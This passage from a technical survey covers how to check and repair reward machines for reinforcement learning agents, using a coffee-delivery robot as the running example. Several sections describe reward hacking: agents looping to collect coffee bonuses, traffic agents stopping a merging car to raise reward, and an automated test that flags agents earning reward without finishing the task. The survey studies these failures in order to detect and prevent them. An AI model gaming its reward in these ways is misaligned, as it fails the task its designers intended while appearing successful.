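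Donnelly and colleagues treat both "true" and "currently true" as success and end the episode. This works for a delivery task, but "never step on a decoration" is currently true after the first safe step, so the agent would succeed immediately. An earlier system, RMLGym, also sends a monitor's verdicts to a reinforcement learning environment, but doesn't give the agent the monitor's state. A designer could run hand-written traces through such a monitor before training. The monitor checks traces against the specification, so its verdicts don't establish whether the specification itself is right.

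A solver can also show where more examples are needed. Krug and Neider build a formula, similar to JIRP's, that has a solution exactly when some symbolic reward machine of a given size fits all the stored traces. A designer could use such a formula to search for a different machine that fits all the examples. If there is one, the examples don't yet determine the task, and a trace on which the two machines differ would be a good one to judge next.

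### The shortest trace on which two descriptions differ

For a more thorough check, a second person who hasn't seen the machine writes the task as a temporal logic formula. A program compiles the formula into a second reward machine and compares it with the designer's.

The program runs both machines on the same labels and keeps track of the pair of states they are in. It tries all one-step traces first, then all two-step traces, and so on. When a trace reaches a pair the program has already seen, the program stops extending it, because any difference it could find from there can also be found by extending the earlier trace, which is no longer. The first difference it finds is therefore on a trace of the shortest possible length.

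Suppose the designer forgot decorations in both $u_0$ and $u_1$. The search can find this trace:

| Label | Faulty machine | Correct machine |
|---|---|---|
| {decoration} | stays in $u_0$, reward 0 | rejecting, reward 0 |
| {coffee} | moves to $u_1$, reward 0 | already ended, 0 |
| {office} | accepting, reward 1 | already ended, 0 |

On a map with at most one mark per square, no shorter trace gives different rewards. If labels can contain several events, the two-step trace {coffee, decoration}, {office} shows the difference. If decorations are missing only from $u_1$, the search finds {coffee}, {decoration}, {office} instead. If the program also compares whether each machine has ended the episode, {decoration} alone shows the difference in the table.

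With four states in each machine and eight labels, the search needs at most $4 \times 4 \times 8 = 128$ steps. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) gives the same kind of bound for comparing two automata built from temporal logic formulas. When the automata differ, its method passes the distinguishing sequence to a language model, which suggests a correction to the formula. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) also runs two reward machines together in this way, but as part of a proof rather than to check a designer's work.

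A difference doesn't always mean the designer's machine is wrong. If the formula lacks the $X$ operator, the program may return the single step {coffee, office}, and the two people have to decide whether that counts as a delivery. The program also reports a difference if the machine gives a small penalty for each step, so it's often better to compare only which traces succeed, although that comparison can't find mistakes in the reward values.

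### The best policy on a known map

If the designer has a model of the environment, including the probability of each action's results, a program can calculate the best policy without training. This takes very little time on the 108-square office map, where the product has only 216 working pairs. Once the policy is fixed, a model checker can test its behaviour. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021) uses PRISM, which checks whether a probabilistic model satisfies a temporal logic property.

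For the coffee task, the property could be "with probability at least 0.99, the agent delivers the coffee without breaking a decoration". In the building used earlier, the machine without decoration guards fails because its best policy crosses the decoration on step 4. A machine with a penalty of 0.20 for breaking a decoration also fails, but one with a penalty of 0.25 passes.

The property has to refer to events in the environment. "The agent never enters the rejecting state" would be useless here, because a machine with missing guards doesn't enter that state when the agent breaks a decoration.

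Several details affect how to read the result:

- **Ties.** If two routes have the same return and only one crosses a decoration, the program might happen to choose the clean one. The designer should therefore ask for the highest chance of breaking a decoration among all the best policies.
- **Narrow margins.** With the 0.25 penalty, the best policy is correct, but the shortcut returns almost as much, so an agent with small errors in its estimates could still take it.
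- **Unavoidable failures.** Suppose every route passes three decorations, with a 2% chance of slipping onto each. Even the most careful agent then breaks one about 6% of the time. To avoid blaming the machine for this, the program should also calculate the best probability that any policy can achieve.
- **Other maps.** The 0.25 penalty passes on the original map but fails after someone locks a door. Repeating the check with each door locked in turn would find this before training.

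The table shows the first check likely to catch each fault (worked out here for the coffee machine, as an illustration):

| Fault | First check that catches it | Why cheaper checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Guards "coffee" and "decoration" | guards | |
| No decoration guards in $u_1$ | reachability of the rejecting state | every label still fits exactly one guard |
| 0.2 for every pickup | cycles | the states and guards are correct |
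| $u_0$ and $u_1$ merged | example traces | the smaller machine is well formed |
| Penalty of 0.20 instead of 0.25 | best policy on the map | both penalties give the same graph |
| Cost of 0.1 per step, no penalty for a decoration | best policy on the map | every trace ends correctly |

The last two faults depend on the length of the routes, so checking the machine alone can't find them. Large or continuous environments may be too complex for an exact calculation. Manganaris and colleagues describe a weaker alternative called falsification, which searches for behaviour that violates a specification but proves nothing if it finds none.

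### What researchers have checked in practice

Most of these methods come from standard automata theory and software testing, and only some have been demonstrated on reward machines in published work. Of the work already described, RM-VLM covers overlapping guards and comparison with a second machine, and ARM-FM covers positive cycles, though only as a condition in a proof. Published examples of designers running all the checks on a reward machine are hard to find.

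*MOVEMO* (Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, 2018) describes what seems to be the closest example, a system that checks a reward function before training. Its reward functions are networks of timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks and variables. These can do more than the reward machines defined earlier but, like them, give rewards according to their current states.

The designer models each goal as an automaton and writes properties that the rewards must satisfy. The model checker UPPAAL tests these properties for all combinations of inputs, with continuous quantities such as speed divided into steps. If a property fails, UPPAAL shows a counterexample and the designer revises the model. Another program translates the finished model into a monitor that gives the agent its rewards.

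Mallozzi and colleagues tested this on a simulated racing car, using six automata with 21 states in total. One property required the speed reward to be negative whenever the car was more than 10 km/h below its target speed on a straight road. They report that the checks helped them fix mistakes in the reward functions, but they don't say how many or what kind.

Their second example shows that a property can be wrong too. In words, it requires a positive total reward when an undamaged car is in the centre of the road and within 10 km/h of its target speed. But the "if" part of the printed formula requires both a speed error below 10 and a speed more than 10 km/h below the target. If the speed error means the distance from the target, both can't be true, so every reward function satisfies the property. This may be a printing error. A designer can catch such cases by using the solver to check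 whether the "if" part of a property can ever be true.

They then compared the checked reward function with an existing formula over 100 runs. Without other cars, the agent using the checked function needed about 146 episodes to learn to complete 20 laps, compared with 303 for the existing formula. It also spent 84% of its time in the centre of the road, up from 61%. With other cars, it learned in fewer episodes but was stuck more often, 37% of the time compared with 30%. These results don't measure the benefit of checking, because the two reward functions had different goals and no agent trained on the unchecked version.

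The properties in MOVEMO's examples concern the reward at a single moment. Checking them can reveal a reward with the wrong sign, but not a policy that collects correct-looking rewards in the wrong way over many steps.

### How people misread temporal logic

Comparing a machine with a formula helps only if the formula is right. Greenman and colleagues tested how well people translate between English and formulas. They used answers from 90 students to create questions for three later groups: 57 students, 29 researchers, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. When translating English into formulas, both later student groups were wrong 47% of the time and the researchers 28%. When translating formulas into English, the three groups were wrong between 15% and 24% of the time.

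A follow-up in 2024 by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected over 3,000 answers. Some of its questions covered LTLf. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

| Group | Judging a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students taught LTLf, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students taught LTLf, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
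| 24 respondents from an LTLf symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students before any lecture on temporal logic | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students on the same course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The symposium group included world-class researchers, but many answered in a 15-minute session, and each person got only some of the questions. So their results don't show that experts know less than students. The groups' question sets also differed, so comparing the columns is safer than comparing the rows.

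Several of the errors would produce a faulty coffee machine:

- **Leaving out "always".** This was the most common mistake in writing formulas in the 2022 study. A designer who writes $\neg\text{decoration}$ instead of $G\,\neg\text{decoration}$ bans decorations only on the first step. The compiled machine then has no decoration guards after that.
- **Forgetting what came before.** To say that a red light is on exactly once, 14 people in the 2024 study wrote $F(\text{red} \wedge X G\,\neg\text{red})$. This says that the light eventually goes off for good, but it could have been on many times before. The same formula for "pick up coffee exactly once" allows any number of pickups.
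- **Misreading "until".** $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ requires $\psi$ to happen eventually. Half of the 57 students in the 2022 study and 9 of the 11 who explained their reasoning missed this. A person who makes this mistake might think that an agent standing still forever satisfies $\neg\text{decoration}\,U\,\text{office}$.
- **Forgetting that the trace ends.** Some people wrote or described formulas as if there would always be another step. "Every visit to A must be followed by a visit to B, and every visit to B by one to A" makes sense for an endless patrol. In an episode that ends, the last visit always breaks the rule, so a machine compiled from it accepts only episodes without any visits.

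Slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (*Eventually, Understanding*, 2026) show that some people also misread "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" as requiring $\varphi$ to become false when $\psi$ becomes true. With "holding coffee until office", they would expect the robot to no longer be holding the coffee when it arrives, but the formula allows it to keep holding it.

Greenman and colleagues, who study these mistakes, make one themselves when they describe a common wrong answer, $G(\text{red})\,U\,\neg\text{red}$, as unsatisfiable. Under the standard definition of $U$, the formula is true whenever the light is off at the first step, because $\neg\text{red}$ is then true immediately and $G(\text{red})$ doesn't have to hold. A solver would quickly find a trace like this.

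Every group in the 2024 study was much better at judging traces than at writing formulas. This is a good reason to show a designer the shortest distinguishing trace instead of asking them to reread the formula. Greenman and colleagues also suggest that some people would have avoided mistakes if the questions had asked for one trace that satisfied the formula and one that didn't. Neither study tested how well people judge traces against their own intentions, which is what a designer has to do.

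### When both descriptions leave out the same thing

Checks of a machine's meaning compare it with another statement of what the designer wants, such as a set of judged traces, a formula or a safety property. If both leave out the same requirement, the comparison won't reveal it. A designer who forgot decorations when writing the machine will probably also forget them when writing the formula. Having a second person write the formula helps less if both people work from the same request, "deliver coffee to the office", which doesn't mention them.

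If "decoration" isn't on the list of propositions, the solver can't put it in a label and the program can't include it in a distinguishing trace. In a model of the environment built from the same list, the vase is the same as plain floor, so the best policy can walk over the vase and still satisfy every property.

The designer can reduce this risk by drawing the best policy's route on a plan of the real building and showing it to someone who works there. That person can notice that the route goes through a vase without knowing temporal logic or having thought of decorations in advance.

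## Judging the trained agent and repairing the specification

When a trained agent misbehaves, the fault may be in the labels, the machine or the training, and each needs a different repair. A designer can usually tell them apart by replaying the recorded episode through the machine.

### Replaying a bad episode

Suppose a robot in the building from the earlier example picks up coffee on step 2, breaks a vase on step 4 and reaches the office on step 8. Its reward machine subtracts 0.25 for a broken decoration and lets the episode continue. The designer has a video of the episode and a log of the labels, machine states and rewards.

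The designer starts by comparing the labels with the video. An empty label on step 4 would mean the detector missed the vase. The designer would then correct the label by hand and still replay the trace, because the machine could also be wrong. In this episode, {coffee}, {decoration} and {office} all appear on the right steps.

Next, the designer checks the rewards the machine gave, which were $-0.25$ on step 4 and 1 on step 8, for a return of 0.296. So a delivery with a broken vase got a positive return, but another behavior may get a higher one.

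The last step is to compare this return with the best one available. The safe 12-step route returns 0.314, so the machine ranks the two routes correctly and the agent failed to learn the better one. But if a locked door lengthens the safe route to 16 steps, that route returns only 0.206. In that case the agent has learned what the machine rewards most and the penalty is too small, even though the video, labels and rewards are the same as in the first case.

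| Label on step 4 | Return for breaking the vase | Return for the safe route | Where the fault is |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } | 0.478 | 0.314 | the detector, and perhaps the machine too |
| {decoration} | 0.478 | 0.314 | the machine has no decoration guard |
| {decoration} | 0.296 | 0.314 | the agent hasn't learned the better route |
| {decoration} | 0.296 | 0.206 | the penalty is too small for this building |

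*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows the same ambiguity with ordinary rewards in a small grid world for teaching. The goal is eight steps away and gives a reward of 10, falling into a pit ends the episode, and any other step gives a reward of $-0.1$. If a student changes the pit's reward from $-10$ to either 5 or 20, the agent dives into pits. With $\gamma = 0.95$, walking to the goal returns 6.38. Diving into the nearest pit, four steps away, returns about 4.0 when the pit's reward is 5 and 16.9 when it is 20, so diving is the better choice only when the reward is above about 7.77. The agent therefore dives at 5 because it hasn't explored enough, and at 20 because it is following a bad reward.

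Jueng's tool also records whether the agent chose each action at random to explore. A designer should log this too, since a single random step into a vase during training is weak evidence of a fault.

If the designer can't calculate the best policy, they can steer the robot along the route they wanted and run its labels through the machine to see how much reward it earns. If the agent's route earns more than the intended route, the machine is wrong and more training won't help. If it earns less, the agent probably failed to learn, although some third behaviour could earn more than either. With HRM, the training method's bonuses may be responsible, because they can make the agent break the vase no matter how long it trains.

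*PrefixGuard* (2026) automates part of this kind of diagnosis for language-model agents. It learns an automaton from recorded runs and checks it against rules in LTLf, such as one requiring a "read" action between any two "write" actions. In one example of a failed run, the agent returned an item first, which changed the order's status and blocked a later exchange. In a successful run, the agent completed the exchange. Comparing two runs suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, and the automaton models the agent's behaviour rather than serving as a reward machine.

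The simplest way to repair a reward machine is often to edit the faulty row or number by hand. The designer can then add the bad episode to the example traces and repeat the checks made before training. If the environment gives correct rewards, a program can instead relearn the machine from the traces that contradict it.

### High return and task success

The machine calculates the return, so a high return only means that the agent is good at earning the machine's rewards. For example, the agent that collects coffee forever earns a high return.

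*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* describes a traffic simulation whose reward appeared to encourage fast-moving traffic. Agents with smaller networks let a car merge onto the road, but agents with larger networks exploited a flaw in the reward by stopping that car. The larger networks earned more reward, so someone who looked only at the reward would have preferred them.

The designer therefore needs a measure of success that doesn't use the machine. For the coffee task, a person could count deliveries and broken vases on video. Counting {decoration} labels isn't independent enough, because a detector that misses a vase during training will miss it during evaluation too. The evaluation also needs enough episodes to reveal rare failures. An agent that breaks a vase in 5% of episodes has a 36% chance of breaking none in 20.

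*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models with reinforcement learning, says the typical sign of a bad reward is that the training reward rises while the task metric falls. It also says that when a run fails, the reward is the cause people suspect least often.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into an automatic test. A language model writes reward code, and an agent trains on it for 500 episodes. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the program sends the language model a warning that the agent may be collecting rewards without finishing the task. The model then rewrites the code, for up to three rounds.

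The process raised success on DoorKey, where the agent must find a key and open a door, from 2.3% with no added rewards to 97.6%. On KeyCorridor, it reached 86.7%, compared with 31.2% for code written in a single attempt. But much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model about common mistakes, which the designer can do before the first attempt. When single attempts received the same advice, the extra rounds gave no statistically significant gain in any of six comparisons across three models and two tasks.

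Wang and colleagues call the test a heuristic, not proof of reward hacking, and their experiments used ordinary reward code rather than reward machines. The test would flag even the correct reward machine for the coffee task if it used potential-based shaping, because an agent that stands still gets a return of 0.9 without delivering anything.

### Refining a specification that is too coarse

AutoSpec, from *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, repairs specifications that are logically correct but give the agent too little guidance. Suppose "coffee" is true everywhere in the kitchen, including a storeroom whose door locks behind the robot. "Coffee, then office" is still the right task, but a robot that enters the storeroom can't get to the office.

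AutoSpec uses SpectRL, a language for tasks such as "reach this region while staying inside that one", which a designer can combine in sequence or as alternatives. A program turns the task into a graph of regions, with an edge for each trip between them. AutoSpec trains a policy for each edge and looks for edges where the policy fails too often. It then tries up to four kinds of change, and the paper tests each in a separate navigation problem:

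| Change | Problem in the test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the target region | the target includes a trap | 15% | 85% |
| Enlarge the region to avoid | the shortest route uses a dangerous passage | 30% | 75% |
| Add a waypoint | the trip crosses many rooms | 20% | 90% |
| Keep only starting points that led to success | some starts can't reach the goal | 40% | 80% |
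| Add another route | the direct route is blocked | 0% | no figure given |

The first two rows are the same kind of change. AutoSpec shrinks a target by keeping only the part inside the smallest convex shape around the states where successful attempts ended. In the kitchen, this could exclude the storeroom. Part of the gain in the fourth row may come from no longer counting the hopeless starts, which doesn't help a robot that has to start from one.

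On randomly generated maps with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to 60%, and the average running time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec made no progress with a learning algorithm that explored every edge at once, because the agent never completed the later edges.

The paper proves that any behaviour that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. AutoSpec can therefore make a specification stricter, but can't allow anything the original ruled out. If the designer wrongly requires mail as well as coffee, every refinement will also require mail.

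If a specification doesn't mention a vase, a refinement could rule out the route over it without breaking the guarantee, but AutoSpec wouldn't search for such a refinement. It responds only when the agent fails to satisfy the specification, and an agent that breaks the vase on its way to the office still satisfies it. If the trip is difficult, AutoSpec could even add a waypoint on the route over the vase.

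The experiments used SpectRL graphs, not reward machines. These graphs have no cycles, so applying the same changes to a reward machine for an endless patrol would take further work.

### Asking the designer what they expected

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, treat a misspecified reward as a gap between what a person expected and what the reward produces. A person writes a reward with some model of the environment in mind, and the reward may produce the right behaviour in that model but the wrong behaviour in the real environment.

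Here, an expectation is a constraint on how often the agent visits certain states. If $x^\pi(s)$ is the discounted frequency with which policy $\pi$ visits state $s$, then "avoid $s$" means $x^\pi(s) = 0$ and "visit $s$" means $x^\pi(s) > 0$. A reward is misspecified if at least one of its optimal policies in the real environment violates an expectation.

Sometimes no reward is right in both models. Suppose an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the person has mixed up the switches. A reward that sends the real agent to the safe state would send it to the unsafe one in the person's model, so the person would reject it. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that a method should recover the person's expectations rather than assume there is a single "true" reward to recover.

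Their algorithm starts with the written reward and the person's model:

1. It lists the states that no best policy visits in the person's model. The person may want the agent to avoid these.
2. It lists the states that every best policy visits. The person may want the agent to reach these.
3. It looks for a policy in the real environment that meets all these possible expectations.
4. If it can't find one, it asks about states that cause a conflict, such as "Do I need to avoid this square?", and tries again.

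In the coffee building, suppose the designer chose the 0.25 penalty without knowing about the locked door. The best policy in the designer's model goes around the vase, so the vase's square is on the list of states to avoid. The algorithm may query the designer about that square. Once the designer confirms that it should be avoided, the algorithm rejects any route over the vase, however long the safe route is. It may also have to query the designer about squares on the new route, since the best policy in the designer's model never used them.

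The algorithm could ask about a vase that the designer had forgotten if the environment's states record whether the vase is broken. "Vase broken" never occurs in the designer's model, so it is on the list of states to avoid. But if the designer knows about the vase and leaves out its guard through a coding error, the best policy in the designer's model breaks the vase, and the algorithm treats this as acceptable. Mechergui and Sreedharan state that their work doesn't cover such errors.

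In tests on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares, the algorithm needed an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the grid, and took less than four minutes on the largest ones. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which infers the intended reward from the written one, broke an average of about one to six expectations, but it couldn't ask questions, so the comparison favours the new algorithm. A competing method that does ask questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

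In the tests, a program played the designer and answered every question correctly, which a real designer might not do. The algorithm also needs both models in advance, and encoding a designer's mental model may be harder than fixing the reward. The tests used rewards attached to ordinary states, not reward machines, although the paper notes that extra states can track whether the agent has visited places in a given order.

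### Learning from feedback on behaviour

A designer may find it easier to recognise bad behaviour than to write a rule against it. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, a method that uses such judgments to correct a reward during training.

After each round of training, ITERS shows the user the ten episodes with the highest rewards. Any designer would do well to check these, since a fault in the reward is most likely to appear there. The user marks a short segment of bad behaviour and explains what is wrong, for example by pointing to an action or writing a simple rule. ITERS then generates 10,000 similar segments by keeping the parts that matter and randomising the rest. A neural network learns from these to predict how often the user has marked each kind of segment. In the next round,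 the agent receives a penalty proportional to that prediction, with a strength $\lambda$ that the designer chooses.

Gajcin and colleagues tested this on three ordinary reward functions, not reward machines, with three runs for each setting:

| Task | Fault in the reward | Behaviour marked as bad | Average number of marked segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | steps cost 1 but turns are free | turning four times in a row | 3 |
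| Highway driving | no cost for changing lanes | more than two lane changes in five steps | 123 |
| Managing a shop's stock | no delivery cost | ordering more than five times in a week | 4.3 |

In the grid world, the original reward made the agent spin on the spot forever, because the reward of 1 at the goal didn't make up for what it lost by walking there. With feedback, the agent learned to reach the goal. In all three tasks, the best setting of $\lambda$ brought the agent close to one trained on the correct reward. But the best setting varied from 0.1 to 2 across tasks, and in the grid world a penalty twice as strong as the best one slowed learning. A program supplied all the feedback, and Gajcin and colleagues left a study with real users for later.

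The penalties are deliberately not potential-based shaping, since ITERS has to change which policy is best.

For the coffee loop, the user could mark the segment where the robot steps off the station and back on. ITERS would then add a penalty but leave the faulty bonus in place. With a reward machine, the designer can use the same segment to find the edge that gives the bonus and remove it. ITERS is also less suitable for faults that depend on events far apart, such as delivering an empty cup many steps after spilling the coffee, because the marked segments in these tests were only five or seven steps long.

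### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that would break a separate safety rule. In the coffee building, the rule could be $G\,\neg\text{decoration}$, so the shield would replace any step onto the vase's square. This works even if the designer left decorations out of the reward machine, as long as the shield has their locations. If the shield and the machine use the same faulty detector, both will miss the same vase.

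A shield can also hide a faulty machine. If the machine rewards breaking the vase, the robot may keep trying to break it while the designer sees only safe behaviour. The designer should therefore also log the blocked actions. If the robot still tries to step onto the same vase after long training, the machine may be rewarding it for doing so.

Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't stop the coffee loop, because each step in the loop is safe. Some shields keep the agent out of situations where it can no longer finish the task, but they don't ensure that it finishes.

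### When the shield's own assumptions are wrong

A shield needs assumptions about the environment to predict which actions are safe. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that corrects its assumptions while the agent is running. It uses GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic whose specifications have the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the agent will meet these guarantees". A program can build a shield from such a specification in polynomial time.

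Their main example is a pump in a mine. It has two guarantees and, among its assumptions, one that matters here:

- $G(\text{high water} \rightarrow X\,\text{pump})$: after high water, the pump runs.
- $G(\text{methane} \rightarrow X\,\neg\text{pump})$: after methane, the pump stays off, because it could cause an explosion.
- $G\,\neg(\text{high water} \wedge \text{methane})$: the two never occur together. This is the assumption.

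If high water and methane do occur together, no action satisfies both guarantees. The method detects the broken assumption, pauses the agent and uses ILASP, the program that also learns machines for Prob-IRM, to weaken the assumption so that it allows what happened. Another program then checks whether the agent can still meet its guarantees. In this case it can't, so ILASP also weakens a guarantee so that the pump has to run after high water only if there was no methane.

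The agents trained in a mine where the assumption held, then moved to one where it didn't. The table gives the results in the second mine, averaged over ten training runs for the agents:

| Controller | Episodes that met the repaired guarantees | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | 0% | $-672$ |
| Agent with a fixed shield for both original guarantees | 0% | $-747$ |
| Agent with the adaptive shield | 100% | $-765$ |
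| Fixed controller built from the repaired guarantees | 100% | $-1018$ |

The adaptive shield did much better than the fixed one, though the agent earned slightly less reward with it. But the test scored every agent against the repaired guarantees, and the fixed shield let the agent take any action when the original guarantees conflicted. The adaptive shield also replaced 19% of the agent's actions, so the agent still depended on it.

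The second test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. In the changed version, oxygen started to run out twice as fast below a certain level. The shield dropped its assumption about oxygen and two of its goals for reaching divers, but kept the rule against running out. It then succeeded every time, while the fixed shield built from the original specification always failed. A shield that had the repaired specification from the start was just as safe and earned a somewhat higher reward (76 versus 59), though these averages are from only five runs and vary widely.

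Logic alone doesn't determine which guarantee a shield repair should weaken. In the mine, weakening either guarantee would have resolved the conflict, and Georgescu and colleagues assumed that an explosion was the greater danger. Suppose the coffee robot starts to slide on a wet floor, and the only way to the office passes close to a vase. The repair has to weaken either "deliver the coffee" or "never break a decoration", and the designer should decide in advance which one. The repair also begins only after the assumption fails, so the robot's first slide may already have broken the vase.

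Georgescu and colleagues tested GR(1) specifications with ordinary rewards, not reward machines. They also warn that the repair can be slow for large specifications.

### Repairing the policy instead

If the machine is correct but the agent has learned the wrong route, the designer can repair the policy. In *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, Boetius and Leue (2024) propose a way to do this without retraining from scratch. Their algorithm searches for counterexamples, which are starting states from which the agent enters an unsafe state. It then adjusts the policy to make those starts safe while keeping the return as high as possible, and searches again.

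Simulating a whole episode after every small adjustment would be slow, so a neural network called a safety critic predicts the result. Let $c(s)$ be a number that is negative exactly when state $s$ is unsafe. The critic estimates the lowest value the agent will meet from its starting state:

$$V(s_0) = \min_{t} c(s_t).$$

A negative estimate means the critic predicts that the agent will enter an unsafe state. The critic can be wrong, so the algorithm also corrects it whenever it misses a known counterexample.

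If the search is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists, any policy the algorithm returns is safe, but the algorithm may never finish. Boetius and Leue warn that the critic could forget an old counterexample and let the policy return to its original behaviour, and they suggest keeping earlier unsafe episodes in the critic's training data. They assume that actions have predictable results. They also leave all experiments for later, so nobody has yet shown that the method works in practice, with or without reward machines.

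Policy repair is the wrong choice when the machine is at fault. Suppose the machine has no decoration guards, but the designer separately lists broken vases as unsafe. The repair could teach this robot to go around the vase, but the next robot trained with the machine would learn to break it. For the coffee loop, the search would find no counterexample, because collecting coffee forever is safe.
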